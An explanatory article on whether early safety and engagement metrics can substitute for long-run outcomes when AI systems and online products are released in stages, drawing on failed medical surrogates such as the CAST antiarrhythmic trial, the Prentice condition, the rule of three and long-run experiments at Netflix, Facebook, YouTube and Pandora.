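# When early safety metrics can stand in for long-run outcomes in the staged deployment of AI systems

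## Staged deployment and the conditions for a valid surrogate

Staged deployment is the practice of releasing an AI system to progressively more people, or for progressively wider uses, with a decision before each step. Companies release chatbots, diagnostic software and driverless taxis this way. The decision before a step, or the rule that settles it, is called a gate. At a gate, developers have early metrics that they can measure before a release or soon after it, such as test scores, user ratings and rates of minor crashes. But the decision concerns long-run outcomes such as deaths, lasting harm to users or a severe incident, which may take years to appear. An early metric that developers use in place of a long-run outcome is called a surrogate. The term comes from medicine, where statisticians since the 1980s have studied when such a substitution is sound, and where some well-regarded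 surrogates have failed badly.

### From internal use to full release

A company with a new version of a chatbot might first run evals, which are tests on prepared tasks or recorded conversations, outside live use. Its staff then use the new version for some days or weeks and report problems. Next, the company gives it to a small test group, such as invited volunteers or one user in a hundred, and then to a tenth of its users or to one country. This partial release is often an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the new or old version so that it can attribute differences between the groups to the change. Finally, everyone gets the new version. At each stage, the company can go ahead, hold, or return people to the old version. Other products follow the same logic with different steps. A robotaxi firm, for example, adds districts and cities instead of percentages of users.

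Staged deployment is meant to limit how many people are exposed to a new version while there is little evidence about its safety. If the version has a fault that shows within a week, the fault affects a few thousand people instead of a hundred million. But if a harm takes a year to show, the version will already have passed the checks at every stage. If a company held back each version until it knew how users had fared after a year, it would be studying a product it no longer wanted to sell, and people who stood to gain from the new version would go without it. Some outcomes are also so rare that only the widest stages include enough people to expect even one case.

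The gates therefore rely on metrics collected early and over short periods. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) quote a discussion among technology companies whose top concern was that most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, while the companies want to know the long-term effect. Some gates use no live test at all. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) studies the case where a team ships or drops a change to an AI product based only on eval results. In his running example, a customer-support agent, the eval judges whether each sampled reply resolves the customer's ticket correctly, but the company wants the problem to stay solved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days. Using the eval in place of that outcome needs justification, even though the outcome is only a week away.

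### The antiarrhythmic drugs

The standard warning about surrogates comes from cardiology. In the 1980s, between 8 and 15 percent of patients who recovered from an acute heart attack died within the following year, and about half of those deaths were sudden, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry record. Doctors presumed that arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, caused the sudden deaths. Many survivors had a warning sign, premature beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) reports that ventricular arrhythmia was associated with an almost fourfold risk of cardiac death. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the irregular beats well. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for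 patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and eventually more than 200,000 people a year took them in the United States. No trial had yet tested whether suppressing the irregular beats reduced deaths.

A pilot study of 500 patients, which ended in 1986, showed that doctors could recruit suitable patients, adjust the doses and keep people on treatment. It was too small to show whether the drugs affected mortality. The full trial, CAST, began enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centres. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had six or more ventricular premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Before randomisation, doctors openly tried the drugs on each patient and checked the effect with a Holter monitor, a portable heart recorder. The trial then randomised only the patients whose arrhythmia had subsided. Each received either an active drug or a placebo, and neither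 the patients nor their doctors knew which.

This design favoured the surrogate because it compared only patients in whom a drug had worked, as far as the heart recorder could show. By 30 March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients and randomised the 1,727 (75 percent) who showed initial suppression.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication, gives a relative risk of 2.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. In the final analysis, which Journal Watch summarised, 63 of 755 patients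 on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died. Testing of moricizine continued until August 1991, when it too was stopped because of excess deaths.

The first figures amount to one extra death for about every 22 patients treated. Detecting this harm required a placebo group, because a doctor in ordinary practice could hardly have noticed it. Some heart-attack survivors die whatever the treatment, and when a patient died after their heart trace had become quieter, doctors would naturally have blamed the heart disease.

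Fleming and DeMets report another case, a pooled analysis of six trials of quinidine, a drug used to keep the heart in normal rhythm after doctors have corrected atrial fibrillation. At one year, half of the treated patients were still in normal rhythm, compared with a quarter of the untreated patients. But the death rate was 2.9 percent among treated patients and 0.8 percent among the others.

### The Prentice condition

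In April 1989, four months before the CAST report came out, the statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for what a surrogate has to do. The definitions then in circulation mostly asked for a strong correlation with the outcome, backed by a plausible biological story. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked for more. A surrogate earns the name only if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. He turned this into a working requirement, now known as the Prentice condition: once you know the surrogate, the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome. Write *W* for the treatment (1 for new, 0 for old), *S* for the surrogate and *Y* for the long-run outcome. Then

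$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad Y \perp W \mid S.$$

Prentice's own version of the condition uses event rates. At any time during follow-up, the death rate given the surrogate's history up to that point must not depend on the treatment. He also set a weaker requirement, that the surrogate carry some information about the outcome.

One way to read the condition is that two people with the same surrogate value must face the same risk, even if their treatments differ. If one heart patient has a quiet trace because of flecainide and another has an equally quiet trace without it, they must have the same risk of death. The treatment's entire effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets list several ways this can fail. The surrogate may not be on the causal path of the disease. The disease may affect the outcome through several paths,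 and the treatment may change only the one that runs through the surrogate, or only the ones that don't. Or the treatment may have an unintended action unrelated to the disease, which they consider the most important possibility. They acknowledge that explaining any particular failure is speculative, even in hindsight.

When the condition does hold, the long-run effect follows by arithmetic:

$$E[Y \mid W{=}1] - E[Y \mid W{=}0] = \sum_s E[Y \mid S{=}s]\,\big(P(S{=}s \mid W{=}1) - P(S{=}s \mid W{=}0)\big).$$

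Surrogates are attractive because they require only a short new experiment, which gives the difference in brackets. The other factor, the average outcome at each value of the surrogate, comes from existing records of people followed for years.

Prentice stressed that a surrogate's validity depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but would be unsuitable when comparing cholesterol drugs. Whether cholesterol is a good surrogate also depends on the treatment. In 50 trials of diets and drugs that Fleming and DeMets cite, the treatments lowered cholesterol by 10 percent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent and total deaths by 1 percent. A later Scandinavian trial of simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30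 percent. User satisfaction with a chatbot might likewise be a fair guide to the long-run effects of a faster response time, but a poor guide to those of a change in how readily the chatbot agrees with people.

Researchers can check the Prentice condition directly if they have treatment, surrogate and outcome data for the same people. But at a gate they have two separate datasets, one with treatment and surrogate, the other with surrogate and outcome. Athey and colleagues show that the condition then has no testable implications, meaning that no pattern in the data could contradict it.

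### Comparability

The arithmetic above also borrows a relationship from the past and applies it to something new. Athey and colleagues give this step its own name, comparability, and remark that researchers rarely state it formally although they rely on it constantly. With *X* for what the users were like before the change, it reads

$$P(Y \mid S, X, \text{past data}) = P(Y \mid S, X, \text{new experiment}).$$

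A second clause requires that every combination of surrogate value and background in the new experiment also occur in the past data. This is a problem for AI developers because when a new model scores higher than any predecessor, there are no people with a known long-run outcome at that score, and the prediction becomes an extrapolation.

Advertising gives a simple example of the failure. Suppose a shop's records come from informative advertisements, where people who clicked were interested in the product and many went on to buy it. The shop then tries a clickbait advertisement. Clicks rise without any rise in interest, so a prediction based on the old link between clicks and purchases overestimates sales. Adding a second early metric, such as time spent on the shop's website, removes some of the error. The surrogate index applies this idea by predicting the long-run outcome from several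 early metrics together.

Evidence of harm, like evidence of safety, can be extended only to comparable cases. The first CAST report left open whether its result applied to other kinds of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, accepts that the trial justified a warning for patients with a past heart attack and a weakened heart. But it objects that doctors went on to treat flecainide as dangerous in cardiomyopathies, thickened hearts and stable coronary disease, for which there were no direct data. An AI developer who abandons a method because it once failed in a different product may be making the same mistake.

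### Why individual correlation is not enough

Most of the evidence people offer for a surrogate is about individuals: patients with regular heartbeats live longer, and satisfied users stay with the service. Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." These correlations don't show that a treatment which improves the surrogate will improve the outcome, though it is easy to assume they do.

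*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that even a perfect correlation between a surrogate and an outcome does not make the surrogate valid. When the outcome is plotted against the surrogate, the points in each treatment group can lie exactly on a straight line, but the two groups can have different lines. For example, suppose that lower is better for both measures, and that harm is 0.5 times the surrogate in the control group and 0.75 times the surrogate in the treated group. A treatment that lowers the average surrogate from 10 to 8 then raises the average harm from 5 to 6. Finasteride, a drug that researchers tested for preventing prostate cancer, shows how two such lines could arise when the surrogate is a simple count of cancers, which combines high-grade and low-grade cases. Fewer men on the drug had any prostate cancer, but a larger share of them had the high-grade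 kind, which is more likely to kill.

In operable breast cancer, an early measure can be strongly linked to outcomes among individual patients but only weakly across trials. Patients often receive drugs before surgery, and a pathological complete response means that the pathologist afterwards finds no tumour left. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. At any given time, patients with a complete response had relapses, deaths and similar events at less than half the rate of other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Across trials, however, the treatments' effects on complete response explained only 3 percent of the variation in their effects on event-free survival (an R² of 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25). Critics objected that 12 trials are few, that the treatments differed a great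 deal, and that the analysis did not select patients by tumour subtype. Those are fair points about precision, but even an R² of 0.25 would be a weak basis for approving a drug.

Both can be true for three reasons. The treatment may affect survival directly, for instance through toxicity. Background health may affect both the surrogate and survival, so that patients with mild tumours tend to clear them and survive, whatever the drug contributes. Doctors also respond to the surrogate, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important reason. A patient whose tumour persists gets more aggressive treatment after surgery, and if that works, it removes the difference in survival that the surrogate would have led us to expect. Companies do the same when they give extra support to dissatisfied users.

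A decision-maker here needs trial-level surrogacy, the degree to which effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome across many trials or many past changes to a product. Each trial is one point on a graph, with its effect on the surrogate along one axis and its effect on the outcome along the other. If the points lie close to a line, the decision-maker can predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. A single trial cannot establish trial-level surrogacy, because it gives only one point however many people it enrols.

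A surrogate sometimes predicts the long-run outcome well. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, an analysis of 8 trials with 21,480 patients gave a trial-level R² of 0.85 for disease-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival. It takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so researchers who use the surrogate can get an answer in perhaps half the time. More often, a surrogate predicts the outcome only partly. *Relation between tumour response to first-line chemotherapy and survival* (Buyse, Thirion and colleagues, 2000) pooled 25 trials in advanced colorectal cancer and found that treatments that shrank more tumours did prolong life. But a treatment that halved the odds of no response would cut the odds of death by only 6 percent, and differences in response explained less than half of the differences in survival benefit.

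A strong trial-level relationship can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues use this case to illustrate how new treatments for patients whose disease has already progressed can weaken the link. This is a failure of comparability over time, and AI products change faster than chemotherapy does.

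The Prentice condition and trial-level surrogacy are separate properties, and Schultzberg proves that each can hold without the other. In one hypothetical product, every change affects users' wellbeing entirely through satisfaction, so the Prentice condition holds in every experiment. But higher satisfaction improves wellbeing after half of the changes and worsens it after the other half, so a rise in satisfaction doesn't predict the direction of the long-run effect. In a second hypothetical product, each change raises satisfaction and wellbeing by equal amounts through unconnected mechanisms. The Prentice condition fails in every experiment, yet the effect on satisfaction perfectly predicts the effect on wellbeing. For a company with a long record of comparable changes, that record is more useful than a causal explanation of their effects, and Schultzberg builds a formula for release gates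 on that basis. A company without such a record has to rely on the causal explanation.

### A surrogate paradox in numbers

The worst case is the surrogate paradox, which *Criteria for surrogate end points* defines as a situation in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

Suppose half the users of a chatbot are satisfied with it. A year later, 70 percent of the satisfied users and 60 percent of the others are well, or 65 percent overall. A new version raises satisfaction to 60 percent. If the link between satisfaction and wellbeing stays the same, 66 percent of users should be well after a year, a gain of one point. But suppose the new version also harms users independently of satisfaction, perhaps because they sleep less or see less of their friends, and this lowers everyone's chance of being well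 by three points. Then 63 percent will be well, two points fewer than under the old version.

| | Old version | New version, as predicted | New version, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Well after a year, if satisfied | 70% | 70% | 67% |
| Well after a year, if not satisfied | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Well after a year, all users | 65% | 66% | 63% |

The sum behind the last row is

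$$0.10 \times 0.10 - 0.03 = -0.02.$$

Satisfaction rises by ten points, and each point predicts an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the share of users who are well, so the predicted gain is one percentage point. But the direct effect, which bypasses satisfaction, lowers that share by three percentage points, making the true effect a loss of two. With a million users, the company expects 10,000 more people to be well, but the actual result is 20,000 fewer.

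The company's ordinary checks would not reveal this. Satisfaction did rise, and under both versions satisfied users are still ten points more likely to be well than dissatisfied ones, so anyone who re-examines the correlation will find it intact. The failure shows up when users with the same satisfaction are compared across versions (70 against 67), which is the comparison the Prentice condition concerns. By the usual formula, about 9,000 users on each version would be enough to detect a two-point drop with reasonable reliability. Large services can enrol that many in an afternoon, but they then have to keep the two groups on separate versions for a year to see the drop.

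*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox: a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, the treatment does not worsen the surrogate, and treated people do no worse than untreated people with the same surrogate value. The chatbot meets the first two conditions but fails the third. A developer can confirm the second at the gate, but confirming the third requires knowing the long-run outcomes of people on the new version, which the surrogate is meant to stand in for.

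Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, also raise this objection but use a different method. They assume an old study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new one that measured only the surrogate. They then generate many versions of the link between the two that differ somewhat from the old study's, calculate the long-run effect under each, and count how often it is negative. If only a large change in the link would turn the predicted benefit into harm, the conclusion is fairly safe. The chatbot's predicted benefit was not safe by that standard. The predicted gain was one point, so any direct harm greater than one point would reverse it, and satisfaction would have had to rise by thirty to offset a harm of three points. When the link is weak, a small predicted gain is easily reversed, and a developer can check for this before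 release.

### The rule of three

Sometimes developers can observe the outcome itself, but it has not happened yet. For example, a driverless car may have covered a certain number of miles without a death, or a chatbot may have held a certain number of conversations without a disaster. Such a record is better evidence than a surrogate, and its limits are easy to calculate.

Let *p* be the probability that a single trial (a mile, a trip, a conversation) ends in the bad event. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* in a row without the event is $(1-p)^n$. Now find the value of *p* at which so clean a run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

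$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$$

For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on the probability of an event that has not occurred in *n* independent trials. At 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 3/*n*. For a thousand trials with no event, the rule gives 0.3 percent, and the exact figure is 0.299 percent. For ten trials, it gives 30 percent and the exact figure is 26 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. To bound a risk at one in a million, a developer needs three million trials with no event.

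Suppose that one stage of a deployment passes with *n* clean trials and the next stage runs ten times as many trials. If the true probability equals the rule's upper bound, the next stage will produce about thirty events. The true probability may be far lower, or even zero, so nobody should expect that many events, but the clean earlier stage does not rule them out.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the danger depends on who the user is, ten thousand conversations from a hundred people are closer to a hundred trials than to ten thousand, and the bound is 3 percent rather than 0.03 percent. The system must stay the same throughout, so a developer who updates the model between stages strictly has to start counting again. The conditions must also stay the same. Conversations with staff and invited testers, however many pass without incident, do not bound the risk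 for members of the public such as a lonely teenager or someone trying to make the system fail. Finally, the harm must be one that developers would have seen by the time they counted, so a month of use cannot test for a harm that takes a year to appear.

To judge a release decision, a reader can start by asking what the developers measured early, what they took those measurements to predict, and whether anyone checked the prediction.

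## Online platforms: short experiments checked against long ones

Social networks, search engines and streaming services use machine learning to decide what each user sees, and they constantly adjust these ranking systems. A platform with more than ten million monthly users typically runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run over 100,000. A few of these experiments run for months or years, and they are probably the largest collection of cases where early results can be compared with later ones.

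Much of what platforms have learned about this is unpublished. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) summarize what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a daylong workshop, and add public studies where they found them. The standard problem they consider is predicting how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later, given only a week of data on clicks, likes and return visits. They note that chatbot companies may face a similar problem when they adjust a language model or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation.

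### How a surrogate index works

The most developed method for making such predictions is the surrogate index, which Athey and colleagues formalised. It starts with past users whose early metrics *S*, background *X* and long-run outcome *Y* the company already knows. From these records, analysts fit a function that gives the average long-run outcome for each combination of early metrics and background:

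$$h(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s, X=x].$$

The company then runs a short experiment, measures the early metrics of everyone in it, and uses *h* to fill in the long-run outcome that nobody has seen yet. The estimated long-run effect is the difference between the average prediction in the new arm (*W* = 1) and in the old one (*W* = 0):

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1} h(S_i,X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,W_i=0} h(S_i,X_i).$$

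If *h* is linear, this means weighting each early effect by how strongly that metric predicts the outcome. Suppose that in past data each extra active day in the first week went with nine more active days over the next six months, and each extra saved item went with two more. A new ranking raises active days by 0.05 per user but lowers saved items by 0.1. The predicted effect is 0.05 × 9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.25 more active days per user over six months. The two early metrics move in opposite directions, and the index weighs them using past data rather than the team's judgment about which matters more.

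The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Assignment to the arms must be random, or as good as random once analysts adjust for background. The Prentice condition must hold for the early metrics taken together, and the past data must be comparable with the new experiment. On a platform, the Prentice condition is doubtful however many metrics the index combines, because a permanent change to a feed keeps affecting people after the test ends, and the first week's metrics cannot capture all of those later effects.

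Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, tested the assumptions on 196 past experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. They asked whether the first 20 days predicted day 55. If both assumptions held and the relationship were linear, the formula linking a group's early average to its later average should also link early effects to later effects. The formulas for averages and effects differed, with a p-value of about 0.00002. This is strong evidence that at least one assumption was wrong, but it doesn't measure how far off a company's predictions would be.

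### Nine years of employment from six quarters

The best-known check of the method uses a California job-training programme called GAIN. In the late 1980s, the state randomly assigned welfare recipients in several counties to the programme, and researchers followed them for 36 quarters. Athey and colleagues treated the later results for Riverside County as unknown. In that county, 4,405 people had entered the programme and 1,040 had not. They fitted the index on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using data on who had received training there. The early metrics were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters.

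The true effect in Riverside, averaged over nine years, was a 6.4 percentage point rise in the employment rate, with a standard error of 1.2. The table compares this with estimates from the plain effect on employment so far and from the surrogate index.

| Quarters of data used | Effect on employment so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
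| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect, while the plain effect was almost twice as large as it should have been. Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, and the early advantage faded. The index discounted that advantage because the records from the other counties showed how much of an early gain in employment typically lasts.

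The index was also more precise than the nine-year experiment itself. Athey and colleagues' abstract reports a 35 percent reduction in standard errors, and their detailed employment results show a larger one, from 1.2 to 0.6. Predictions are less noisy than real outcomes because they leave out unpredictable later events in people's lives. But a precise estimate can still be wrong. With one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, which missed the true effect by a factor of six. The workshop participants had the same worry about their own indices. The confidence intervals cover ordinary sampling error but not the chance that an assumption is false, and colleagues stop trusting the method when a long test later contradicts a precise estimate.

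Because they had the full data, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Once they had six quarters of metrics, knowing who was in the programme barely improved predictions of later employment, as the Prentice condition requires. The comparability assumption failed, however, because employment over the nine years was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early record and background, a gap three times its standard error. The estimate may have held up because a gap that affects both arms equally cancels out when one arm's average is subtracted from the other's. Without the Prentice condition, the six-quarter data would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so even the direction of the result depended on that assumption.

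One success in one programme could be luck. Researchers later repeated the exercise on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics, hiding the long-run results and predicting them from early metrics. The surrogate estimates were too low by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever method was used to fit the index. The researchers suspected that the early metrics missed some of the ways the programmes worked, and suggested treating such an estimate as a reasonable lower bound on a benefit. Someone funding a good programme can accept that error, but if the bias is towards zero, the same index would understate a harm.

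Even so, the approach has spread well beyond job training. *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022) lists applications to free college tuition, a monitoring technology for farming in Paraguay, and changes to Twitter.

### Early signs usually hold

The workshop participants mostly thought that a positive short-run effect stays positive in the long run. They also found it hard to improve on a very simple surrogate, the short-run version of the outcome. A company that cares how many people will use its service in six months looks at how many use it in the first week, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. Sigerson and colleagues call this an autosurrogate. An autosurrogate would have failed badly in Riverside, but it is easy to explain to decision-makers, and participants distrusted elaborate indices whose movements nobody could explain.

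Netflix has published the largest test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, studied 1,098 test arms from experiments on personalisation algorithms. They predicted each user's average over 63 days from the same metric on the first 14 days. Netflix would have made the same decision with these predictions as with the full 63 days of data about 95 percent of the time.

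That figure should be compared with about 90 percent, the rate at which a team that launched nothing would have agreed with the two-month decision. Of the arms that a team using the two-week index would have launched, 79 percent were winners, meaning that they had a significant positive effect at two months. The team would have launched 65 percent of all winners. For every 100 winners, it would therefore have missed 35 and launched about 17 arms that were not winners. Those 52 mistakes make up 5 percent of all decisions only if about a tenth of the arms were winners, and launching nothing would have been wrong only for that tenth. The surrogate and the outcome also overlap, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

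A more useful result for safety is that relying on the index would never have led to the launch of an arm with a significant negative effect at two months. About a fifth of the arms had a significant effect, positive or negative, which suggests that roughly 120 were significantly negative. By the rule of three, with no errors in 120 arms, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.5 percent, or somewhat higher because arms of the same test share a control group.

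Zhang and colleagues argue that two-week tests are worthwhile despite their mistakes, because a company could run up to four times as many of them as longer tests and would need only about 53 percent more to make up for the improvements they miss. This reasoning doesn't extend from improvements to harms, because the next good idea can replace a missed improvement, but a harmful change that the test fails to catch stays in the product however many good ones follow it.

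Microsoft's evidence points the same way. Sigerson and colleagues report that researchers there looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and could not find one. This strict definition of a reversal excludes benefits that shrink to nothing or turn into losses too small to detect.

The size of an effect is less stable over time than its sign. When Pinterest tested badges, daily use rose by 7 percent soon after the start, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 percent. Workshop participants thought it common for an effect to shift after the first few days, once the change is no longer a novelty. Other effects build slowly. On social media, a change in ranking takes around a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. Spotify tested podcast recommendations chosen for long-term engagement, and in the eighth week listeners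 who received them spent 1.7 percent more time on podcasts. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) points out that early metrics might severely underestimate what such a policy achieves.

Advertising is the clearest example of an effect that builds slowly. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly divided almost 35 million listeners of the Pandora music service into nine groups that heard different amounts of advertising for 21 months. The most exposed group heard over twice as many advertisements as the least exposed. Listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising as a month-long experiment would have shown, according to the abstract of a seminar at the Toulouse School of Economics (2019). The one-month estimate had the right sign, but a company that used it to set its advertising would have lost far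 more listening than it expected. The time needed to measure an effect also depends on the outcome. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that when Pandora changed the advertising load for over seven million users, the effect on subscriptions settled within six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year.

### Where the sign reverses

Most of the exceptions involve a few kinds of change. Participants named changes to signals of content quality or relevance, game changes that get players to spend more but then drive them away, and some pricing tests. The exceptions involving quality are the best documented.

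Facebook randomly assigned a group of users to a feed whose ranking formula had fewer terms for content quality. The group was a holdout, meaning users whom a company excludes from one or more changes for a long time so that it can compare them with everyone else. The largest effects came from switching off the terms that demoted clickbait and pages built mainly to carry advertisements. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that after one month the group was more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4 percent more items. A team judging the quality terms at that point would have had a good case for removing them, but after two years the group was less active than other users.

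YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook saw a similar result when it began to send only the notifications it judged relevant. Time on the service fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. In both cases, a gate based on two weeks of data would have blocked a change that served the company's own long-run goal.

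A plausible common cause of these cases is that low-quality material often attracts clicks, so removing it lowers engagement immediately, while users' trust that a visit will be worth their time changes over months. An early metric can even improve when the product gets worse, as a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing shows. The company deliberately made results less relevant for some users, who had to rephrase their searches more to finish the same task. This raised the number of searches in the first week, which could have been mistaken for success, but these users gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

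In all these cases, experts can name the change's weak point in advance, so a company can test changes to quality signals for longer than changes to a button. But the list of known weak points comes only from reversals that appeared in sufficiently long tests.

### Why the record may flatter

Participants thought that published work exaggerates reversals because they make better stories. There are also several reasons to expect the opposite error.

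Long experiments are expensive, so companies run them selectively. WeChat's search service ran only two long experiments on single changes in the period that *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) covers. Teams usually end a test early when the effect is very large in either direction, and they reserve long holdouts for the changes they consider most important. A new change with an unusually large early effect may therefore be unlike any that has been tested for long. Teams also stop obviously bad changes within days, so long experiments mostly cover changes that looked good or harmless. Using their results to predict how a harm will develop requires assuming that harms develop as benefits do.

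The users in a short experiment are also a selected sample. A one-week test over-represents the most active users and misses anyone who stays away that week. These active users may respond differently from occasional users, who are part of the long-run population.

A surrogate can also stop being useful because people start aiming at it. One participant described a platform where use on day 7 had correlated with use on day 60 across past experiments. A team could then raise day-7 use by sending everyone a notification every seven days. People who come back on their own after a week probably like the service, but tapping a reminder is much weaker evidence of that. The past data would still show a strong correlation, and nothing in them would reveal that the new change wasn't comparable to the earlier ones. This problem is usual at a release gate, because once a metric decides which changes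 ship, teams look for changes that move it.

Even a set of long experiments can suggest a link between early and late effects where none exists, because the early and late results contain the same random error. Suppose that by chance the group given a change has slightly more heavy users than the control group. Those users will use the service more in both the first week and the sixth month, so the change will appear to have a positive effect at both times even though it did nothing. Across many such tests, the early and late estimates will be correlated.

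Write the true early and late effects as *s* and *l*, and the errors in measuring them as *e* and *u*. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, a straight line fitted through many experiments has the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,l)+\mathrm{Cov}(e,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

When true effects are small, as they usually are on a mature platform, the error terms outweigh them. Analysts can check this by shuffling the labels that record who received which version, which removes any real effect. The estimated effects on two metrics will still be strongly related if the metrics are correlated across individual users. The same objection applies to the Netflix comparison, because its two-week and two-month results came from the same people.

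### Better ways to check

Splitting each experiment removes the shared error. Analysts randomly divide the users in every past test into two halves, each containing treated and untreated users, and estimate the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but a chance surplus of heavy users in one does not carry over to the other, so Cov(*e*, *u*) drops out of the formula. Noise in the early effect still flattens the line, but it cannot create a slope when the true effects are unrelated. Companies can also enrol more users in each test, rely on the experiments with the strongest effects, or estimate the shared error and subtract it. A release rule needs a related correction for noise.

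The source of the past records matters as much. Most surrogate indices are built from observational data, in which heavy users score high both early and late because they have more free time or like the service. Researchers compared a wide range of observational methods with the results of Pandora's long experiment. Some of the methods used rich controls and repeated observations of the same listeners, but the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Workshop participants therefore preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments by comparing early effects with late ones, as in the trial-level approach from medicine. This requires at least as many long experiments as the index has metrics, and few companies have enough relevant ones. Two organisations reported that observational indices had led them to much the same launch decisions as the long-run outcome, but participants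 cautioned that such checks often have too little data to reveal a failure.

Because the assumptions had failed at DoorDash, Hartog and colleagues instead predicted a new experiment's late effect from past experiments whose early effects had followed a similar path. They tested the method in the order in which decisions arise, training it on the first 50 to 140 experiments and predicting the next 50. Its errors were smaller than those of surrogate methods based on each arm's average outcome. They could not compare it with the standard surrogate index, which requires data on individual users. Matching on early effects also doesn't protect against a harmful change whose first three weeks look like those of a good one.

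A company may care less about the exact long-run effect than about whether its rule makes good decisions. Netflix replayed candidate launch rules on 123 past tests to estimate how much each rule would have improved the company's main long-run metric. The tests resembled the ones the rule would later govern, mostly attempts to raise engagement through better recommendations. A new combination of early metrics did better than the existing one, and Netflix adopted it. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company has since computed the new combination for 257 tests. This method requires no assumption about how the early metrics cause the later result, but future changes must resemble past ones. Participants warned that even the simple autosurrogate can do poorly for a new product or a radical redesign.

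None of these techniques replaces long experiments, since each needs some to learn from or check against. Sigerson and colleagues recommend running a few even if the design is imperfect. Long tests take extra engineering work, and their results can be hard to interpret. Many holdouts withhold a whole series of changes from some users, or compare those users with others on a version that engineers keep improving, so a difference after a year may have no single cause.

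### Use is not harm

The later results in this record nearly all measure use or money, such as visits, watch time, subscriptions and advertising revenue. These are sensible goals for a company but poor measures of harm, so when a short test agrees with a long one, the company learns that early use predicts later use, but little about harm. Someone who sleeps badly because of a feed may still open it every morning and count as a retained user in both tests.

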